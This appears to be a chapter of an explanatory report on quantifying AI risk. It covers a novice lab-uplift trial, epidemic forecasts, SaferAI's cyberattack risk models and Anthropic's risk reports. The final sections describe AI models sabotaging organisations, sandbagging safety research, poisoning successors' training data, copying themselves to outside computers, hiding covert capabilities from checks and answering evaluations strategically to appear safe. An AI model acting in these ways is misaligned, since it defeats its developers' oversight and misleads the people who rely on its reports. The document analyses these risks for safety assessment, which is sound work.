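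The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 80% and 63% (*P* = 0.025). The researchers tested several tasks and did not adjust for this, so one *P* value below 0.05 is weak evidence. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps within the tasks, but these are not 21 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

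### How 0.79 became 1.42

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added a Bayesian analysis of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. For the core tasks, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79.

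The estimates differ mainly because they use different data. Only nine people completed all the core tasks, whereas the Bayesian analysis used everyone's success or failure on each of the five tasks. It also assumed that the effects of AI access on different tasks are related, so good results on one task raise the estimate for the others. This assumption is a judgement that is plausible for tasks that need similar skills, but less so if the AI models are good at one task and give wrong answers on another.

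A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before seeing the data. The researchers used "weakly informative" priors, which discourage extreme values but allow moderate ones. Most of the change from 0.79 to 1.42 therefore probably comes from pooling the tasks. The researchers' four versions of the analysis gave broadly similar pooled estimates, but the versions differed in structure, not in their priors.

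With so few successes, a stronger prior would have mattered a great deal. In an invented example, two analysts look only at the main outcome. One expects no uplift, and the other expects AI access to double the success rate. Each is 95% sure of being right to within a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, the trial's standard error is about 0.61 and each prior's standard deviation is about 0.35, so the weight on the trial is

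(1/0.61²) / (1/0.61² + 1/0.35²) ≈ 0.25

The other three quarters of the weight stays on what each analyst already believed.

| Analyst | Ratio before the trial | Ratio after the trial | Probability that AI helps, after the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expects no uplift | 1.0 (0.5–2.0) | 0.94 (0.52–1.7) | 42% |
| Expects a doubling | 2.0 (1.0–4.0) | 1.6 (0.87–2.9) | 93% |

Both analysts used the same data correctly. A report that gave only "93%" would mostly reflect the second analyst's prior, so it should also give the result from the data alone and the results under at least two priors.

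### Why the volunteers failed

The low success rate may partly reflect the materials people chose, so it doesn't by itself show that laboratory skill can't be learned from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Under the original coding, 56 people had chosen the right materials and 12 of them (21%) then succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people had a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%.

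That figure probably overstates the benefit of choosing correctly, since people who did so may also have been better at lab work. Still, it means that bad advice from the AI models explains some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. A report should therefore state that the trial's results are for mid-2025 AI models.

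One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and proposes about two trials a year to check the quicker tests. The author also warns that a trial measures an AI model together with people's ability to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped with troubleshooting. The trial could therefore underestimate how much AI would help a practised user. On the other hand, the organisers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

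### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also surveys people about human extinction, tried to estimate the harm directly in 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then answered again under various assumptions about AI models and safeguards. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

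| Assumption | Probability of an epidemic in 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include keeping frontier models' weights private, protecting the models against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and legally requiring DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. The experts judged that these measures together would remove almost 90% of the added risk, but nobody had tried them at this scale, and no experiment in the study tested them.

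A high test score raised the median slightly more than AI models enabling half of non-experts to make a virus, which is also odd, because a test score is only indirect evidence that novices could do so. Perhaps the experts took an early high score as a sign that AI would be much more capable by 2028. A conditional forecast reflects everything the forecaster would infer from the condition, so it does not estimate the condition's causal effect.

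### When the condition came true

Most respondents expected AI models to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

For a single consistent forecaster, the probabilities must satisfy

*P*(epidemic) = *P*(match) × *P*(epidemic | match) + *P*(no match) × *P*(epidemic | no match)

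A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matches the team must, to be consistent, put the chance of a match at 20% or less (0.3/1.5). If the forecaster then learns only that the match has happened, their estimate should rise to 1.5%. Group medians need not follow this arithmetic exactly, but a reader could fairly conclude that the panel's estimate was now about 1.5%.

A later survey by the same institute didn't confirm this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 passed the test. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The panels differed, and some respondents may have learned in the meantime to take test scores less seriously.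 Whatever the reason, a conditional forecast should not automatically become the current estimate when its condition is met.

The 77 respondents also predicted the outcome of the Active Site trial before seeing it. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. So forecasters underestimated how quickly AI models would improve on the written test and overestimated how much they would help novices in the laboratory. Making all the forecasts more pessimistic, or all of them less so, would not correct both errors.

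After learning the trial's result, 65 people estimated epidemic risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Giving these 15 more weight would have the same weakness as Bamber and colleagues' scoring of ice-sheet experts, since predicting the trial well is little evidence that someone knows how many people want to start an epidemic.

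### The spread behind a median

In the second survey, the middle half of the first-round estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The median of 0.3% does not show the disagreement between people who think such an epidemic very unlikely and people who would expect one about once a century or more often.

The error bars in the 2025 memo are 95% intervals for the median. They show how much the median might change with another sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagree. If the institute surveyed thousands of people, the bars would become very narrow even if respondents still differed by a factor of 200.

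Parry and colleagues found much closer agreement in the second round, which they interpret as growing consensus. But the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result. Some may simply have moved towards the group, which would narrow the range of forecasts without making them more accurate.

### Why the two results cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the yearly risk of 0.3% by the uplift of 1.42 to get 0.43% would count some of AI's effect twice, because respondents who gave a probability for 2028 had presumably already allowed for the AI models they expected by then.

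The two figures also describe different people and events. The trial measured the average volunteer, while the risk of an epidemic depends on the very few people who would want to cause an epidemic and who might have more training, time or help. The forecast also includes accidental releases from laboratories, which have little to do with novices. If novices with bad intentions accounted for a tenth of the risk, a 1.42-fold uplift would raise the total by about 4%, assuming every other step stayed the same. But AI models could also affect those other steps, for example by helping with planning, which the trial did not measure.

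Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, whereas multiplying by five would give 1.5%. If 50% of novices succeeded, the median rose to 1.3%. Both results roughly fit the assumption that a little over a third of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays fixed. That share is a judgement, because no experiment has measured it.

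### Filling in the missing steps

An explicit risk model can at least show where such judgements enter. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents one for attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti later became a senior author on the Active Site trial. The model has six inputs: how many people there are of each type, what share could make a virus, what share would get past other obstacles, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. Of these, a laboratory trial can inform only the share who could make a virus.

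Righetti estimated the present risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI models let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with workable attack plans, the estimate rose to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. The probability rose only sevenfold while the number of people who could carry out an attack rose elevenfold, largely because Righetti assumed that graduates without laboratory training are less likely to try than trained biologists. The assumed chance that a person tries in a given year is always below one in a million, which is far too low for any survey to measure.

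The two estimates share most of their uncertain inputs, such as the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, so the ratio between them is less uncertain than either figure. The overlap between their ranges therefore doesn't mean the increase could easily be zero. Eleven reviewers gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, which is some support, although they had access to Righetti's analysis.

The 10% condition is close to the invented safeguard rule above. The upper end of the trial's interval for the difference was 6.9 points, which is evidence that mid-2025 AI models had not met the condition. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the trial used stand-in tasks and eight weeks may be too short.

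### Reporting each result with its own range

A report on biological risk can put these results in one table, provided it explains each range.

| Quantity | Estimate | Range | What the range covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra share of novices completing the core tasks with AI (Hong and colleagues) | −1.4 points | −9.9 to 6.9 points | Sampling error in one trial, at 95% |
| Ratio of success rates on a typical similar task (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Sampling error, given the pooling and the priors, at 95% |
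| Human-caused epidemic in 2028, before the trial's result (Parry and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.005% to 1% | The middle half of 77 people's estimates |
| Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, per year (Righetti) | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% | One author's uncertainty about the inputs, at 90% |

The first row is the most objective, because another laboratory could repeat the trial. The second adds assumptions, which other analysts can change because the code is public. The last two rest mainly on judgement, and they estimate the probabilities of different events.

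The forecasters' answers about future trials suggest a way to connect the rows. Before a trial starts, a developer could publish the risk estimate it would adopt for each possible result, such as 0.3% if 5% of novices succeed with AI and 0.7% if 25% do. These estimates would still be judgements, but once the result was known, readers could check whether the developer kept to them. If its new estimate differed, as the later panel's differed from 1.5%, the developer would have to explain what else it had learned.

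## Quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

A developer that wants to announce in advance what risk estimate it would adopt for each test result needs a method for converting test results into risk estimates. The fullest attempt so far, by the non-profit SaferAI, covers cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models that convert an AI model's test scores into expected damage in dollars per year.

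Cybercrime is well suited to quantitative modelling because attacks happen every day and police forces, government agencies and security companies publish figures on them. Even so, most of the inputs that determine a model's estimate are judgements.

### Four factors multiplied together

Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They range from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to espionage by a leading state. For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated four factors:

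expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

They first estimated the factors for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. They then estimated the factors again for attackers with unrestricted access to an AI model of a given ability.

In an invented example, 200 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Suppose AI adds 10% to the number of groups, 20% to their attempts and 10% to the damage per success, and raises the success rate from 10% to 15%. The total grows by a factor of

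1.1 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.1 ≈ 2.2

In this example, expected damage more than doubled, although no factor rose by more than half. Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues attribute an increase to each factor in proportion to the logarithm of its growth. The success rate would account for 52% of the increase here. In their own results, no factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor.

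The probability of success is itself a product, much like a path through one of the event trees in the reactor studies:

*P*(success) = *P*(*s*₁) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *P*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the steps of the attack. Murray and colleagues took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives. They assumed that an attack fails if any step fails, so an expert only has to judge how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier steps have succeeded. If three steps have chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, the attack has a 10% chance of success. Each step either works or fails, so the risk models can't represent a partial success that makes a later step harder.

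### From a test score to a question for experts

Murray and colleagues used two public benchmarks to represent an AI model's ability. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from security competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no natural ranking, so they combined four rankings made by an AI model and asked a security expert to check part of the result. The rankings let them ask what each factor would be if an AI model could solve a given task and every easier one.

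Real AI models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. In the best published BountyBench result at the time, the AI model solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113, then counted up from rank 1 for as long as the total stayed at or below 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

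The rule then selects the hardest task at or below that level that the researchers had asked the experts about. For the human panel, they chose a task ranked 13th in the text of their appendix but 16th in a table there. If 16th is correct, the rule should have selected the task ranked 3rd, and the human estimates for the 2025 AI models would probably have been lower.

### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Murray and colleagues used a version called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

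The nine experts considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. The protocol lets experts choose this confidence level themselves because elicitation research suggests that doing so reduces overconfidence. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds.

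Much of that discussion concerned how much one can infer from a test score. Some experts thought that criminals' reputations and entry fees limit the number of ransomware groups, and that AI does not remove those barriers. Many found it hard to tell from coding exercises whether an AI model would help negotiate a ransom.

The answers also varied in quality. One expert gave a figure one third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same estimate at every level of ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they might if they knew they were outliers. The correlation for individual experts ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore about as confident when they were far from the average as when they were close to it,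 though the whole group could be wrong.

### Fitting curves to the answers

A computer cannot draw random values from a best guess and a range until someone chooses a curve to fit them. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues used the beta distribution, a flexible curve that lies between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used the PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a lower bound *a* and an upper bound *b*. With a most likely value of *m*, its mean is

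*μ* = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

If the fitted bounds are 50 and 1,050 attackers and the most likely value is 100, the long upper tail pulls the mean up to 250. The PERT distribution also assigns zero probability to values above the upper bound *b*. This is a drawback when modelling damage per attack, where a few enormous losses may make up much of the total. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such tails separately in future.

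A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' curves. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values. Over many runs, the results formed a mixture distribution in which each expert had equal weight.

### Why a mixture differs from an average

Suppose two experts, Ines and Tom, agree that a successful attack costs $1 million. Ines expects 100 attacks a year, of which 2% succeed, so her total is $2 million. Tom expects 400 attacks, of which 10% succeed, so his total is $40 million. Leaving aside each expert's own uncertainty, there are three ways to combine them:

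| Method | Possible totals | Mean | Chance that the total exceeds $12 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick one expert for each run (a mixture) | $2 million, $40 million | $21 million | 50% |
| Pick an expert separately for each factor | $2 million, $8 million, $10 million, $40 million | $15 million | 25% |
| Average the inputs, then multiply | $15 million | $15 million | 100% |

If a risk threshold were set at $12 million, the choice of method could determine whether a developer crossed it. Averaging the inputs gives 250 attacks with a 6% success rate, which neither expert believes. Picking an expert separately for each input can pair Ines's number of attacks with Tom's success rate, or the reverse, which adds two combinations that neither expert gave. The mixture keeps each expert's answers together and takes half of its runs from each expert.

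That advantage disappears if a report gives only the mean, because readers could mistake $21 million for a compromise between the two experts. A mean can also depend almost entirely on one person. If eight of nine experts put the damage at $2 million and the ninth at $200 million, the mean is $24 million and the median is $2 million. Similarly, in the real study, the mean of the human panel's results lay above the middle half of the distribution, so at least three quarters of the runs gave a lower figure. A report on nine experts could easily print all nine totals, which would show readers how many experts' estimates led to a high total.

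The distribution shows only the experts' uncertainty about *expected* yearly damage, which is an average over good and bad years. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim to support claims about the probability that damage in a year exceeds a given amount. To support such claims, the cyber risk models would need to add chance variation from year to year, as the reactor studies did with their risk curves.

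### Results from the nine scenarios

The human study was expensive and covered one scenario. Murray and colleagues simulated experts for all nine scenarios by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five security specialists with different backgrounds. A human expert looked through the answers for implausible values.

Expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI models of October 2025. The largest relative increase was in amateur email fraud. The estimates were considerably higher still with an AI model that could solve every listed task.

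Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so they were likely from the start to find increases in most of them. The count of seven in nine therefore does not measure what share of cybercrime AI makes worse.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues identify a second cause, which has nothing to do with attackers. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the PERT example above, suppose that a simulated expert raises the best guess from 100 attackers to 110 but gives bounds of 60 and 160. The mean becomes

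(60 + 440 + 160) / 6 = 110

The best guess rose by 10%, but the mean fell from 250 to 110, so a reader who saw only the means would conclude that AI reduces the risk.

Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario for smaller companies, so their estimates can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 55% lower, the total would be 11 times lower. The two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk could therefore differ by more than a factor of ten.

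The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and sometimes predicted that an AI model able to solve harder tasks would help attackers less. Murray and colleagues think the simulated experts may have underestimated total risk throughout, which would affect the eight scenarios that had no human panel.

They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but published them so that other experts could point to the particular estimates they dispute, which is hard to do with a word like "significant". They consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. Such comparisons would be reliable if every estimate were too low by the same factor, as with the rankings from the Reactor Safety Study. But narrow ranges cause a larger error where the baseline was more skewed, so they could also change the order of the scenarios.

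### AI models have passed the tests

The October 2025 results are based on one AI model that solved 55% of the Cybench tasks its developer ran and another that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. Progress had already been fast, since GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. AI models have since improved far beyond the October 2025 level. METR's estimated time horizons have grown more than sevenfold since GPT-5, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes benchmark saturation, in which AI models solve nearly every task, as a growing problem.

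The estimates for an AI model that solves every task are therefore now the more relevant ones. Once an AI model has solved the hardest task, further improvement cannot change the expected damage in these risk models, so their estimate for a much stronger AI model would be too low. To correct this, analysts would need harder tests and would have to question the experts again.

### Which inputs were measured

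| Input | Where it came from | Measured or judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark scores | Published test results | Measured |
| Difficulty of Cybench tasks | Fastest human times | Measured, as a rough proxy |
| Difficulty of BountyBench tasks | Rankings by an AI model, partly checked by an expert | Judged |
| Ability level assigned to a score | A rule devised by the analysts | Judged |
| Baseline attackers, attempts and damage | Incident reports and industry figures, reviewed by an expert | Partly measured |
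| Baseline success at each step | Sparse data and case studies | Mostly judged |
| Effect of AI on each factor | Nine human experts for one scenario, simulated experts for all nine | Judged |
| Choice of scenarios and steps | The analysts, with advice from security experts | Judged |
| Shape of the curves and equal weights | The analysts | Judged |

The risk models are meant to estimate the effect of AI, but in every scenario that estimate is a judgement. Murray and colleagues point out that even the baseline data are poor. Criminals rarely reveal failed attacks, and companies often keep successful ones quiet to protect their reputations. Controlled trials could replace some of the judgements about AI, but nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's intelligence service, or of an AI model that does not exist yet.

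### Starting from a risk threshold

SaferAI's analysts work forwards from an attack to the damage, whereas *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts with a level of risk that society would find intolerable and works backwards to the conditions that would cause it. The paper proposes connecting these conditions in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a set of possible states whose probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it. SaferAI's risk models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones in which the steps form a chain.

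In an invented network with two variables, there is a 30% chance that an AI model is highly capable of fraud. If it is, the chance of crossing the threshold is 40%, and otherwise it is 5%. The overall chance is

(0.3 × 0.4) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.155

If tests then show that the AI model is highly capable, the estimate rises from about 16% to 40%. Conversely, if the threshold has been crossed, the probability that the model was highly capable is 0.12/0.155, or 77%. Jackson and colleagues would use such calculations to find which capability or defence matters most. Their networks include defences as variables, whereas SaferAI's risk models do not account for defenders who respond to AI.

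Jackson and colleagues also describe a way to combine judgement with data by treating an expert's opinion as a sample. Suppose an expert thinks that 20% of employees open a certain kind of deceptive email, and analysts give this opinion the weight of 50 observations. A study then finds that 80 of 200 employees opened one. The combined estimate is (10 + 80)/250, or 36%. If the opinion had the weight of 500 observations, the estimate would be 26%. A report should state this weight, just as it should state the priors used to analyse a laboratory trial.

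So far this is a proposal. Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks, for email fraud, and published no risk estimate. They found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, a step SaferAI gave to its experts. Larger networks also need many numbers. A variable that depends on five others with three states each requires 3⁵ = 243 separate distributions.

The threshold is also hard to define. Jackson and colleagues criticise AI developers for thresholds that depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", but their own sample threshold includes "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and they concede that it has some of the same faults. Somebody must decide what counts as dramatic before a network can estimate the probability of such a shift. SaferAI's unit, dollars of damage per year, is narrower but much easier to check. However,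 a dollar estimate does not establish when a developer should stop, and Jackson and colleagues are right that statistics cannot settle what level of risk is intolerable.

### Assumed independence

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, co-written by lead authors from both approaches, criticises most current risk models, including their own, for assuming that inputs are independent. An AI model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Touzet and colleagues, who include several SaferAI analysts, also find that published estimates tend to overlook dependencies.

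SaferAI's method already accounts for some of the dependence between estimates. Experts judge each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, and all their answers refer to the same level of AI ability. Each simulation run also uses only one expert's answers, so an optimist's estimates stay together. But the method doesn't account for how the errors in one expert's answers may be related. An expert who has underestimated how much AI adds to the number of attacks has probably underestimated the damage too, but the simulation draws the two values independently.

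Correlation between the factors can greatly change the estimate. Suppose total damage is the product of four factors, and an expert thinks AI is equally likely to triple each one or leave it unchanged. If the factors are independent, total damage rises 16-fold on average, with a 1 in 16 chance of rising 81-fold. If all four rise or none does, it rises 41-fold on average, with a 1 in 2 chance of rising 81-fold.

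One of the modellers replied to this criticism in the comments on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, saying that copulas could represent the dependencies. Copulas are functions that link separate distributions so that high values tend to occur together. But experts who already have 50 estimates to make would have to supply the additional parameters that copulas need. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with its own correlation.

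This is a good reason not to ask for 45 correlations, but analysts can check whether correlations matter without asking for any. They could run the simulation once with independent factors and once with all of an expert's factors rising and falling together. The second run gives the highest mean that the expert's stated ranges allow. If both results fall on the same side of a risk threshold, the missing correlations probably do not matter for decisions based on that threshold.

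### Missing scenarios

Nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime. They leave out entirely new kinds of attack, for which the baseline is zero, so there is nothing to multiply. The workshop paper concludes that many current methods may give only lower bounds on total risk, which can help rank defences but cannot show that an AI model is safe.

SaferAI's figures should not be described as a lower bound. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers get past every safeguard on the AI model and that defenders do not improve, because attackers had been able to bypass safeguards and usually adopt new tools sooner than defenders. These assumptions raise the estimate, while leaving out some scenarios lowers it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. A developer should list both the assumptions and the missing scenarios, and state whether each raises or lowers the estimate.

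### AI models as judges of AI risk

Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided the simulated experts' estimates, and its own Cybench score helped to define the level of ability they were judging. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls this kind of setup circular. If developers' training gives their AI models a mistaken picture of what AI can do, the estimates will contain the same mistake. The paper also warns that more capable models might recognise what the questions are for and answer strategically. Nothing in SaferAI's results suggests that this happened, and the low estimates may only reflect caution, but a model answering strategically to appear safe would also give low estimates.

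The case for using AI models to make these estimates is mostly practical. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that they can make thousands of estimates cheaply, repeat them when threats change, and give reasons that people can inspect. Few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, and 34 of the 43 experts SaferAI approached did not take part. AI models have also shown some skill at answering forecasting questions that later resolved.

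Agreement with a human panel is weaker evidence than such a record, because the nine humans disagreed widely and nobody knows whether they were right. Analysts could instead test the simulated experts with seed questions, as Bamber and colleagues did with ice-sheet specialists, and draw those questions from security data too recent for the AI model to have seen in training. They could also put the same questions to AI models from several developers, although these models learn from much of the same text and may share errors. Until such tests exist, simulated estimates belong in a separate column from human ones, with the name of the AI model that produced them.

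## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

SaferAI published figures for cyber risk but advised against relying on the exact numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly avoids numbers and describes its models' catastrophic risk in words such as "low". Under its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, has reviewed parts of these reports and sometimes disagrees with the reasoning even when it accepts the rating.

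### What "very low" referred to

The ratings below concern harm that an AI model might cause by acting on its own, against its developer's intentions.

| Report | Risk rated | Main AI models | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 (pilot) | Misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that relies on it | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
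| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described the August change as a rise from "very low" to "low", omitting the words "but not negligible". The omission may matter because a summary table in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates sabotage "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research only "very low". The two labels presumably mean different things, but the summary doesn't define either. Just below the table, Anthropic describes all of its priority risks as "low".

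The pilot report didn't define its levels by a threshold either. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose the name "risk report" because they were not claiming to have reached any predetermined level of safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains "very low but not negligible" by quoting Anthropic's statement that the AI models pose no "significant risk" of such actions, but "significant" is also undefined.

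In its February discussion of sabotage, Anthropic quantified the size of the harm but not its likelihood. It prioritized sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by 50% or more relative to what it would otherwise be. It said such sabotage would be "very unlikely" if AI models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight.

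This leaves room for very different estimates, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one reader puts the chance of a global catastrophe from other causes at 2%, and thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of sabotage that would raise it by half, to 3%. The added risk is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Another reader puts the two chances at 10% and 1 in 10, so the added risk is 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200. That is 50 times as high, but both readers might call their own figure "very low".

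The ratings are also hard to compare over time because, between February and August, Anthropic renamed the risk category and changed which AI models the category covered. Anthropic also has to specify which future risks a statement covers. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that some passages referred only to failures like those it had found in that model, not to all future alignment risks.

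### The August risk model

In August, Anthropic set out its argument as a formal risk model. It defined a computation inside an AI model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic wrote for the AI model. An honest mistake does not count. The risk is the total harm to expect from such computations after safeguards have done their work:

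*R* = Σᵢ (*P*ᵢ × *H*ᵢ × *U*ᵢ) + *R*(other pathways) + *R*(engineered)

*P*ᵢ is the probability that misalignment of type *i* occurs, *H*ᵢ is the expected harm if it does, and *U*ᵢ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The sum covers three types of misalignment that arise by accident in training, and eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. These pathways include an AI model underperforming on safety research, poisoning its successors' training data, or copying itself to outside computers. The other two terms cover unlisted pathways and misalignment that someone introduced on purpose.

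The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August gives the main claims, which supply words for most of the factors:

| Type of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it does | Chance that safeguards prevent the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive (shows up across many situations) | Very unlikely | No level given | Somewhat likely |
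| Unknown, severe and context-dependent (shows up only in some situations) | Combined with harm | Low | Likely |

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so the conclusion depends entirely on the factors, which are hard to multiply when they are expressed in words. In the second row, "very unlikely" could mean 1% or 10%, and "somewhat likely" to be prevented could leave 25% or 45% of the harm. Multiplying the lower figures gives 0.25%, and multiplying the higher ones gives 4.5%. Cooke raised the same problem about chains of climate findings.

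Anthropic bases the "very unlikely" in that row on four arguments. It considers severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier AI models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments in which it deliberately trained AI models to misbehave, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained the current models, and "unlikely" given its tests of the current models. Together, the arguments can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them. Suppose each argument alone would lower the chance of misalignment from 50% to 20%. If they are independent, each divides the odds by four, and together they lower the chance to about 0.4%.

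But the arguments share a weakness. They draw heavily on the fact that Anthropic has not seen such misalignment, which is good evidence only if an AI model could not hide it. Anthropic's first claim is that its AI models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the checks on them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false, as thezvi notes. Suppose that, after seeing all the evidence, an analyst still gives the first claim a 5% chance of being false, and that in this case the four arguments are worthless and the chance of misalignment stays at 50%. The overall chance is then

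(0.95 × 0.004) + (0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.029

This is about seven times the earlier answer, and most of it comes from the 5%. A fifth argument with the same weakness would hardly help, as in the example of the technician who services both emergency pumps.

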